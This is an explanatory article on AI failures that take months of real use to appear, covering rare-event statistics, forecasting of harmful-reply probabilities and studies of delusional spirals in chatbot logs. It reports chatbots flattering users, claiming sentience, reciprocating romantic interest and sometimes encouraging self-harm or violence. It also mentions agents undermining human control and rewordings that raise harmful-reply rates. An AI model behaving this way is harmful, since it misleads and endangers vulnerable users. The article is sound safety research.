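# AI Failures That Take Months of Real-World Use to Surface

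## Why some AI failures take months to appear

A slow-surfacing failure is an AI failure that people can observe only after weeks or months of real use. Many well-known failures appeared much faster. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update that caused its model GPT-4o to flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update endorsed people's doubts, fed their anger and pushed them towards rash decisions. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April. Anyone who typed a few messages could see the fault because it showed in single replies.

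A chatbot could give only tolerable replies and still leave its regular users trusting their friends less after five months than they did at the start. Reading the replies would not reveal this failure, because it is a change in the users that takes those five months to develop. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call such changes longitudinal effects, meaning effects that emerge or grow stronger the longer a person uses the system. "Slow-surfacing failure" is a broader term because it also covers failures that are discovered late for reasons unrelated to how long any one person has used the system.

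### Models, memory and misalignment

A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. They then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A chatbot lets people exchange messages with such a model. An AI agent runs the same kind of model in a loop with tools. It searches the web, runs code or sends messages, then uses the result to choose its next step, sometimes for days without anyone checking each step.

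A model can take account of only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, or the user starts a new conversation, the model loses access to the earlier text unless the product has persistent memory, which stores information from one session for use in later ones. Persistent memory therefore lets a system carry its own mistakes forward, whereas without it only the user carries anything over between conversations. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that a wrong assumption can persist in memory just as easily as a useful preference.

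Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, as GPT-4o did that April. It is one form of misalignment, in which a system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines misalignment as any behaviour out of line with "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent". This includes both an agent that deletes the wrong files and one that undermines human control.

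### From first use to repair

A failure goes through several stages before it is remedied. Suppose that in January a woman starts talking to a chatbot about quarrels at work (exposure). By March she no longer asks her colleagues what they think (onset of harm). In May her sister remarks that she hardly speaks to anyone but the chatbot (first observable sign). In August a researcher who has been following several hundred such users concludes that the chatbot contributed (attribution). In October the developer changes the model (action).

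The observation time, from first exposure until someone can detect the failure, runs from January to May. It has two parts, which need different remedies. The first, from January to March, is the onset delay. The isolation begins in March, so no instrument can detect it before then. At most, an instrument could find an early marker, a quickly measured sign that stands in for the later harm, and somebody would first have to show that the sign predicts the harm. From March to May the harm exists, and a better questionnaire or a more attentive sister might have caught it earlier.

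Finding the cause of a harm can take longer than noticing it. Li and colleagues point out that if a person grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing, the person may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. A slow loss of confidence in one's own judgement also leaves less clear evidence than a dangerous answer, which investigators can copy and inspect. Averages can hide harm to a minority when most people are doing fine. And by August the developer may have replaced the model the woman started using in January, so the researcher has to work out which version had which effects.

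Li and colleagues argue a position and report no measurements of their own. They warn against treating every change in a user as harm, and cite studies in which AI companions gave users momentary relief from loneliness over a week of use.

### Four sources of delay

Some failures surface late because they are rare. For example, a chatbot might confuse two drug names and recommend a dangerous dose once in ten million conversations. Developers can test a new model by conversation replay, having it answer recorded conversations from real users, but a run of a million samples would probably miss a failure that rare, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). How soon the failure appears in public use depends on the number of conversations. The first case would take about 100 days on average at 100,000 conversations a day, while a service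 with 100 million a day would have around ten cases on its first day.

Other failures build up in one person or one agent. Li and colleagues illustrate this with someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and supplies more of them, until the user finds it hard to consider others. Similarly, an agent that keeps a small firm's books might mistake a quarterly bill for a monthly one in its first week, save the error to its persistent memory, and base four months of forecasts on it.

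These failures depend on exposure duration, which is how long the same person or agent has been using or running the system. Observing a million new users on their first day won't reveal a failure that appears only after a hundred days of use.

*Affective AI Safety* (2026) treats long-term harms as different in kind from those of a single exchange, partly because the timescale affects whether the person can perceive the harm. It proposes this classification without measurements to support it. *Position* (2026), a paper on building language models for their users' well-being, offers somewhat more concrete evidence in the form of testimony from families. They describe weeks of growing reliance, withdrawal and lost sleep, sometimes ending in a break with reality, and rarely describe a single catastrophic reply. These accounts establish that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is or what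 would have happened to the same people without a chatbot.

A third kind of failure arises only when many people use the same AI. Suppose most applicants for office jobs start using the same assistant to write their cover letters. Every letter improves, but after a hiring season or two, employers can no longer tell candidates apart by their letters. They rely on personal recommendations instead, and applicants without connections lose out. A tester could not find this failure by examining any single conversation, or even by following one applicant for ten years.

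Finally, a failure may exist from the first day without anyone noticing. For example, a coding assistant might leave a security check out of the login pages it writes. Customers can still log in, and an auditor finds the hole eight months later. The onset delay is zero, and the whole wait was avoidable because an auditor would have found the same hole on the first day.

A failure can be both rare and slow to appear. If a harm affects one regular user in ten thousand, and only after four months, then watching a million people for a week will not reveal it, and watching a thousand people for a year will probably not either. Finding it requires watching tens of thousands of people for at least four months.

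### How researchers measure a slow effect

A randomised trial is the standard way to find out what caused a change. Researchers randomly assign volunteers either to use a system or to do without it (or use a different version), then compare the groups. Because assignment is random, the groups differ at the start only by chance. If the group assigned to a chatbot ends up lonelier by more than chance would explain, the chatbot caused the difference, which can't be explained by lonely people seeking out chatbots.

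Researchers usually report such a difference as an effect size, which is the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. If the comparison group averages 50 on a loneliness questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10, and the chatbot group finishes with an average of 52, the effect size is (52 − 50) / 10 = 0.2. When scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means the average chatbot user is lonelier than about 58 per cent of the comparison group.

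Small effects can only be detected reliably in large trials. With the usual 5 per cent false-positive rate, a trial needs roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 1,600 in each group for an effect of 0.1. Yet even an effect of 0.1 matters when a product has very many users. If serious loneliness begins two standard deviations above the average, raising average loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations increases the share of seriously lonely people from about 2.3 to 2.9 per cent, or some 600,000 more people among 100 million users. None of them could tell from their own experience that loneliness had risen among users overall.

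Trials also end too soon. The five controlled studies of chatbot use that Mitchell and colleagues describe lasted between three and twelve weeks, so a harm that begins in the fifth month would not appear in any of them. Participants drop out, the volunteers are not typical of users at large, and people may talk differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations.

### The case for releasing AI in steps

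Developers have long known that they cannot foresee everything, and OpenAI's answer is iterative deployment: releasing AI systems in steps and correcting each from what real use reveals. In an earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI proposed to release weaker systems first in order to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios, and said it wanted "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the company's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.)

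OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, according to *How we think about safety and alignment*. On that view, it made sense to treat even weak systems with great caution, as the company did when it initially held back GPT-2. It now expects a continuous series of ever more useful systems. In such a world, it argues, the best way to make "the next system safe and beneficial is to learn from the current ...", and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), adds that people need to understand and adjust to each level of capability because "society and technology co-evolve, and that requires time". Altman also says that this approach is not meant to be the company's only safety strategy.

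Releasing AI systems early has advantages. Real users bring situations that no tester thought of, and mistakes do less harm while the systems are weak. The GPT-4o episode was embarrassing, but the method worked. OpenAI released an update, users complained, and OpenAI withdrew it, all within days.

But the method depends on how quickly flaws appear. Developers release one system, watch it, and build what they learn into its successor. If a flaw takes longer to appear than the gap between systems, the successor is released with the same flaw, more capability and perhaps more users. That gap can be short. The Decoder reports that, by the research group Epoch AI's count, the lead for most capable model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The count covers all laboratories together, so one company's own models may follow each other more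 slowly. At the median pace, a failure that takes six months to surface would come to light after the lead had changed three or four times.

Finding a flaw late still has some value, since later models may share it and developers can then correct it in all of them. How well such findings apply to future models is uncertain, and OpenAI describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

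Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the approach on other grounds. He thought the safety statement tilted the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The statement also says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, but slow-surfacing failures still strengthen his concern, because evidence of a delayed harm does not yet exist on release day. Governments face the same problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), prepared with the help of more than 100 independent experts, calls the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

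One remedy is to lengthen the gap. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them, and concludes that no laboratory can responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wants to slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that extra time would now be well spent because today's models can teach researchers far more than those of 2023 could.

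The waits under discussion are short, however. Amodei has proposed that companies hold a new model back from their own AI research for 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has committed to 14. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put these figures into a forecasting model. They found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Four months is enough for a failure that surfaces in weeks. The bookkeeping agent's error might just surface in that time, and the woman who began confiding in her chatbot in January would have reached May.

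The other remedy is to shorten the wait. Replaying recorded conversations takes hours or days. A language model prompted to act as a user can simulate months of conversation in an afternoon, and an early marker might serve as a proxy for a harm that has not yet begun. It is an open question whether these faster laboratory methods can reveal what months of use would, and the answer may differ between rare failures and those that build up in a person. The stakes are highest if, as some researchers argue, there may be only one chance to align a sufficiently powerful system correctly.

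## Rare failures and the number of uses needed to find them

When a failure is merely rare, how long it takes to surface depends only on how much the system is used. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A failure that happens on average once in 200,000 uses has a 63 per cent chance of appearing within 200,000 uses and a 95 per cent chance within 600,000.

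Testers have usually run n tests without a failure and want to know how high the failure rate, p, could still be. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result, known as the rule of three, means that after n uses without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, at least one failure would have turned up more than 95 per cent of the time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with no recorded complications.

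The table turns the rule into waiting times for a small service and a large one.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean uses needed | At 1,000 uses a day | At 100 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days | 3 seconds |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 20 months | 9 minutes |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 82 years | 7 hours |

The largest chatbots receive more messages than the last column allows for. If a service has 900 million weekly users and each sends ten messages a week, it receives about 600,000 messages every 40 seconds. No laboratory test comes near that volume, which is why Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect events that nobody observed during development to become prominent after release.

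Rare failures happen quickly at this scale, but somebody has to recognise them, and one odd reply among 600,000 looks like noise. OpenAI does not expect conversation replay to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and finding a kind of failure that nobody has described yet is harder still. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, assumed that their automated audit would reliably spot a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 sampled replies, and an allowance for up to ten new kinds, they could count on finding only failures that occur at least once in 35,000 replies. The rule of three would have given about one in 230,000 for a sample of that size.

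### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A test with no failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate might be just under 3/n or zero, and the two call for very different decisions about release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from such a test.

A language model's replies are partly random, so a model may refuse the same dangerous request 9,999 times and comply on the next attempt. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A single reply shows only whether the model failed that time, while the elicitation probability shows how likely it was to fail. A researcher can estimate it by sampling many replies to the query, or can calculate the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful sentence,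 which takes far less computation.

Most queries in a test set have tiny elicitation probabilities, and a few have larger ones. Jones and colleagues looked at how the highest values grow as the number of queries rises. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the tiny probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record values such as the worst flood in a century, suggests that the upper end of such scores should follow a simple pattern. Let S be the fraction of queries that score above some value ψ. Among the highest scores, log S should fall roughly along a straight line as ψ increases:

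log S = aψ + b

They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the score of the riskiest query among n, they set S to 1/n and found the corresponding score on the line.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10^−6), and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000 (10^−4). The tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and the straight line implies that each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third. The exponent would reach about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000. At 100,000 queries, the worst query should elicit the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, so a developer who had seen only refusals in testing would still expect failures at that scale.

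To test the method, Jones and colleagues prompted a version of Anthropic's Claude to write 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics concerning dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They divided these into small test sets and large sets that stood in for public use, then compared the forecast for each large set with its actual worst query. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts for misuse fell within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 per cent across all the sizes they tried. That margin is wide, since a forecast of one in 60 could turn out to be one in 600, but the forecast is much more useful than knowing only that the test found no failures. The method also tended to err on the side of caution, underestimating the worst query 34 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

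Researchers also forecast the risk that at least one reply, across all queries, will contain a specific harmful sentence. This risk can be high even when each query is very unlikely to elicit the sentence. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting it, the chance that at least one will is 63 per cent.

The largest simulated deployment in these experiments was at most a thousand times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a million-fold extrapolation, and nobody has checked that the line stays straight that far. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that a line fitted to ten points is fragile.

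Later work has mostly tried to measure elicitation probabilities better. Jones and colleagues relied largely on the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can give the same information in many wordings. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead estimated the probability of any harmful reply in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. To show how much a single sample misses, they first sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small openly available model. With the randomness switched off, it replied harmfully to 1.6 per cent of them. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent.

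Drawing ten thousand samples per request takes too much compute for routine use, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the distortion. A harmful reply that the altered model is a thousand times more likely to give than the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. The corrected estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

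Rewording a request can make a harmful reply much more likely. In one study, a second model paraphrased each request 25 times, with no attempt at trickery. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19 per cent with the worst paraphrase. A tester who measured only the original wording would have missed this risk.

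Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers rarely have. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's replies. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if one prompt in ten produces a long reply, and one in ten of those produces a longer one, four such steps reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. Testers then don't have to draw tens of thousands of prompts. Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4, produce extremely long replies, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. But their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier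 and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift sampling effort towards unfinished replies that seem to be heading for the failure.

These techniques give sharper estimates for particular events or queries. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes that task from the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, which is better suited to anticipating when failures will emerge as use grows. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecasting method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. For their smallest Qwen model, in a case they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low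 by a factor of about 60.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of the problem to rare kinds of input. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attack prompts made up 0.32 per cent of all prompts. By the formula at the start of this section, a test set of 44 prompts has an 87 per cent chance of containing no such attack, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94 per cent chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains no attacks, the forecast line describes only the ordinary prompts, however carefully it is fitted. Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. In their two main experiments this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60, though they have tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

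### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Both the rule of three and the straight-line forecast treat uses as independent draws from one unchanging pool. Real use differs from this in at least three ways.

Failures cluster in certain users. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous replies only to people in a particular state of mind, who make up one user in 5,000, and does so in one of every 40 messages they send. The average rate is one in 200,000 messages. If a developer checks 600,000 messages from 600,000 different people, about 120 of them will be vulnerable, and the chance of catching at least one dangerous reply is 95 per cent. If the same number of messages comes from 600 heavy users who send 1,000 each, the chance that any of them is vulnerable is only 11 per cent. The developer will probably see no failures and may conclude that the rate is below one in 200,000, even though the sample contained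 only 600 independent observations. In the other 11 per cent of cases, the developer would typically see about 25 failures, all from one person.

Future uses also differ from past ones. Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same source, but they note that attackers adapt and that people use more capable models for new purposes. The mix of uses also shifts while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that they typically varied more within the life of one model than they changed from one model to the next, though changes OpenAI made to the system's instructions may explain some of this. An absence of failures in March is therefore weaker evidence about September than the sample size would suggest.

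Some deployments are too small to reveal rare failures quickly. If a hospital uses an AI system to help diagnose a rare disease in 20 patients a week, it needs almost three years to accumulate the 3,000 error-free cases that would rule out an error rate of one in 1,000. The billions of messages that pass through public chatbots offer little help because they contain few such cases. Companies that use new models internally before release have the same difficulty. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. If a sample of that size showed no serious failure, the rule of three would still allow a rate of up to one in 40,000 sessions, and a single failure by a coding agent with access to a company's systems might do serious harm. The main ChatGPT sample, of about 1.3 million conversations, could not make up for the small internal sample because it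 left out business customers, coding agents and programs that call the model directly.

### Why more users cannot replace more time

All of these methods extrapolate from few uses to many, but not from a short period of use to a long one. Angell and colleagues, for example, cover single exchanges and leave longer conversations to future work.

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, which gives the chance of seeing a failure at least once in n uses, holds only if p is the same at every use. For a harm that builds up in a person, p is zero at the start. A million people who each use a chatbot for their first day and 2,740 people who each use it for a year both supply about a million person-days. Suppose the chatbot harms one regular user in 500, never before the end of the third month. The first group will show no cases, however large it is, because nobody in it uses the chatbot for long enough. The second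 should show five or six, the earliest of which could appear in the fourth month.

Even when a study runs long enough for a harm to appear, the number of people in it determines how rare a harm it can rule out. If none of the 2,740 people was harmed in their year, the rule of three would put the rate of harm below about one in 900.

The time before harm appears varies from person to person, so a very large group of users will include some who are harmed quickly. If one user in 100 eventually comes to harm, and one in 1,000 of those does so within a week, a million new users would produce ten cases in their first week. Those cases could be a valuable warning, but they would be hard to notice among the users who would have fallen ill anyway unless somebody already suspected the chatbot.

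Drug regulators worked through the same problem decades ago. ICH E1, an international guideline that appears as the European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), covers drugs for the long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening. It sets three separate numbers:

- about 1,500 people should take the drug in total, including those who take it only briefly;
- 300 to 600 should take it for six months, at the doses doctors will prescribe;
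- at least 100 should take it for a year.

The guideline expects trials to characterise well the side effects that occur in about one patient in 100 within three months. The six-month group is meant to show whether common side effects become more or less frequent with time, and to detect delayed ones that affect between 0.5 and 5 per cent of patients. The one-year group is included because some serious side effects may begin only after six months. If none of its 100 patients has one, the guideline treats that as reasonable assurance that the true one-year rate is no more than 3 per cent, by the rule of three (3/100). The guideline does not expect trials to characterise side effects rarer than one in 1,000.

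Regulators do not let a company make up for shorter treatment by treating more patients. Treating 1,500 patients for 24 days would supply about as many patient-days as treating 100 for a year, but would provide no data on the seventh month. A bound of 3 per cent is also loose. If a product had 100 million regular users, three million could come to serious harm without exceeding that bound. The one-year group also requires a product that stays the same for a year, which AI developers rarely offer.

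The guideline's numbers are based on the observation that most side effects first appear within a few months, but its drafters acknowledged that information about timing was incomplete. They therefore listed circumstances that call for larger or longer studies, such as animal tests that point to late harm or experience with related drugs. For chatbots, families' testimony about growing reliance is the equivalent of experience with related drugs.

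## How delusions build up over long chatbot use

The most detailed evidence on how a harm builds up in one person concerns delusions. A delusion is a belief that someone keeps no matter how strong the evidence against it. It is one symptom of psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality and may also hallucinate or think incoherently. Since 2025, journalists and psychiatrists have described people who developed delusions after weeks or months of talking with a chatbot.

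Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) retells his story from press reports.

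The press calls such cases "AI psychosis". Some researchers prefer "AI-associated delusions", because the delusions usually appear without the other symptoms of psychosis and the phrase leaves open whether the chatbot caused them. Researchers use "delusional spiral" for a long exchange in which user and chatbot strengthen each other's false beliefs. Only long observation can reveal these spirals if they take months to develop, but better reporting could reveal them much sooner if they develop in days or weeks and then go unnoticed for months.

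### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Outsiders had previously known these exchanges mainly from excerpts in the press. Participants came from a public survey and the Human Line Project, a support group. Their logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Eleven of the logs are dated and span 346 to 1,006 days each, though that includes any ordinary use before the spiral.

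The researchers first read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing one kind of message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. They then had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, score from 0 to 10 how well each message fitted each code, giving it the three preceding messages as context. A score of at least seven counted as a match, or at least nine for the codes about violence and self-harm and a few others.

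To check the model, several of the researchers coded 560 messages by hand. The model agreed with the human majority on 78 per cent of them. It missed only eight of the 191 messages that the humans counted as matches, but it also flagged 116 that they did not. False alarms were much more common for some codes than others. The humans confirmed 13 of the 14 sampled messages in which the model had found a chatbot claiming feelings or consciousness, but only four of the 13 in which it had found the chatbot ascribing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas.

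Averaged over the participants, users endorsed a delusional belief in 15.5 per cent of their messages, and the chatbot did so in 29.4 per cent of its messages. The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2 per cent of its messages and affirmed the user in 65 per cent. The model used to label the messages also marked 37.5 per cent as expressing grand significance, which is probably too high because human reviewers accepted few of those matches.

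Many delusional spirals started from ordinary use. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had been through one. The interviewees often began with practical tasks, then moved on to emotional support, role-play or working intensely with the chatbot on grand theories. Several came to believe that the chatbot was alive. One of Moore and colleagues' participants used a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

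One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Moore and colleagues read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. In the three messages after a suicidal thought, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 per cent of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10 per cent. After a violent thought, it discouraged violence in 17 per cent of cases and encouraged it in 33 per cent. The figures on violence are shaky, because human reviewers agreed with the model on only three of the ten sampled replies it had coded as encouraging violence, and three of the ten it had coded as discouraging it.

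Moore and colleagues also looked at which messages preceded longer conversations. They counted how many messages remained after each one, then compared messages that carried a given code with messages at the same relative point that did not. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, it was more than 50% longer. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to reciprocate and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

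Declarations of love may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to make them. The regression does not adjust for differences between participants, so a few who both flirted and wrote at great length could account for much of the pattern.

The study also has no comparison group. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, and they had no logs from heavy users who were unharmed. A chatbot that affirms a deluded user in 65 per cent of its messages may affirm other users just as often.

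### How flattery can mislead a careful reasoner

Even people who are not gullible may talk themselves into a delusion with a chatbot. Chandra and colleagues tested this possibility with a mathematical model of an ideally rational user.

The simulated user wants to know whether a vaccine is safe. In the simulation it is, but she initially puts the chance at 50 per cent. In each round of conversation, she says the vaccine is "dangerous" or "safe", choosing at random in proportion to how likely she thinks each is. The chatbot then looks up two relevant facts and reports one of them, truthfully or not. She updates her belief using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

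Each fact is weak evidence. If the vaccine is safe, a fact points towards safety with probability 3/5, and if it is dangerous, with probability 2/5. A naive user takes every reply as an honest report of a randomly chosen fact. When she hears one that points towards danger, her odds that the vaccine is dangerous rise by a factor of

(3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5

A reply that points towards safety divides the odds of danger by 1.5. If she has heard n more replies for danger than for safety, her odds are therefore 1.5^n to 1. A lead of eleven replies gives odds of about 86 to 1, or 98.9 per cent, and a lead of twelve gives 130 to 1, or 99.2 per cent. Chandra and colleagues count 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood as a catastrophic spiral, so a lead of twelve is enough.

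An honest chatbot would rarely supply them, since only two facts in five point towards danger. A sycophantic reply instead supports whatever the user has just said, by inventing a fact if necessary. Suppose the chatbot is sycophantic in a share π of its replies and honest in the rest, and that the user currently gives the falsehood a probability p. The chance that the next reply supports the falsehood is then

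πp + (1 − π) × 0.4

With π = 0.8 and an undecided user, the chance that the next reply supports the falsehood is 48 per cent. After one net confirmation, p is 60 per cent and that chance rises to 56 per cent. After four, p is 84 per cent and the chance is about 75 per cent. As the user becomes more confident in the falsehood, she voices it more often, and each time the chatbot is likely to confirm it. A few early replies can determine which belief she settles on. In the simulations, some users quickly became sure of the truth and others became sure of the falsehood.

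Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Almost no users spiralled into delusion with a fully honest chatbot, but half did with a fully sycophantic one, because it confirmed whichever opinion they voiced first. Even at a sycophancy level of π = 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than with the honest chatbot. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic one at every level.

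The outcome depends heavily on how sycophantic real chatbots are. Chandra and colleagues take a rough figure of 50 to 70 per cent from SycEval, a test that uses mathematical and medical questions. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) report in *An Echo Chamber of One* that, on the same test, models gave up a correct answer for a user's wrong one in only 14.66 per cent of cases. If π were that low, the formula above would stay below one half for every value of p, and only an unlucky run of replies could bring a user to 99 per cent.

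### Chatbots that tell only the truth, and users who know better

Two remedies suggest themselves, and Chandra and colleagues simulated both. Developers could stop chatbots from inventing facts, or they could warn users about flattery.

A chatbot that reports only true facts can still choose which ones to report. When the vaccine is safe, the chance that at least one of the two facts points towards danger is 1 − (3/5)² = 64 per cent. A sycophantic but truthful chatbot can therefore support a worried user's fear 64 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for an honest one. With π = 0.8, it takes one net confirmation to tilt the odds of the next reply towards the falsehood if the chatbot can invent facts, and three if it must tell the truth. In the simulations, restricting the chatbot to true facts made spirals rarer, but they still increased with sycophancy.

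A warned user knows that the chatbot may flatter her but not how often, so she estimates the rate of flattery and the safety of the vaccine together. Warned users spiralled much less often than naive ones, but when the probability of a flattering reply (π) was between 0.1 and 0.5, they still spiralled significantly more often than with an honest chatbot. Spiralling became less common from 0.6 upwards because frequent flattery is easy to spot.

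When the two remedies were combined, spirals were still rarer than among naive users, but warned users were more vulnerable to a flattering chatbot that told only the truth than to one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that flattery is harder to detect when a chatbot selects truths than when it invents claims. Real cases offer some support for the finding that warnings are not enough. Torres, for example, kept spiralling after he came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy.

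The model leaves out much that protects people. Its user hears from nobody except the chatbot, and she finds the false claim as likely as not before the conversation starts. Few people start out that unsure about whether they live in a false universe. Someone who gave such a claim one chance in a million would need 46 net confirmations to reach 99 per cent, and she would hardly ever voice it for the chatbot to confirm. Fiction and role-play may get around this, because people can voice an idea in a story long before they believe it. The model also counts rounds, not days. A person who exchanges a hundred messages a night could get through all of its rounds in a day or two, while someone who asks one question a week would need almost two years.

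### Why a spiral keeps going

Chandra and colleagues' chatbot responds to the user's latest opinion and ignores what it said earlier. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for the influence of both the user's latest messages and the chatbot's own earlier ones. They used the logs of 19 people recruited through the Human Line Project and media contacts, a sample of 390,447 messages that is largely the same as Moore and colleagues' collection. They labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, then estimated how strongly earlier messages predicted later ones.

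They distinguished four pathways of influence: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, from the user's own earlier messages to later ones, and from the chatbot's own earlier messages to later ones. Each message that endorses a delusion adds to a running total for its pathway, and the total fades a little every turn:

new total = e^(−λ) × (old total + new endorsements)

Here λ is the rate of fading, and half of the influence disappears after ln 2 / λ turns (the half-life). If new endorsements arrive before the old ones have faded, the total grows. The total times the pathway's strength is the amount added to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that the next message endorses a delusion.

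The table gives Mehta and colleagues' estimates. The fourth column, calculated from the strengths and half-lives, shows how a single delusional message changes the odds at the next opportunity.

| Pathway | Strength | Half-life in turns | Odds at next message multiplied by | Average addition to log-odds over all messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 0.24 |
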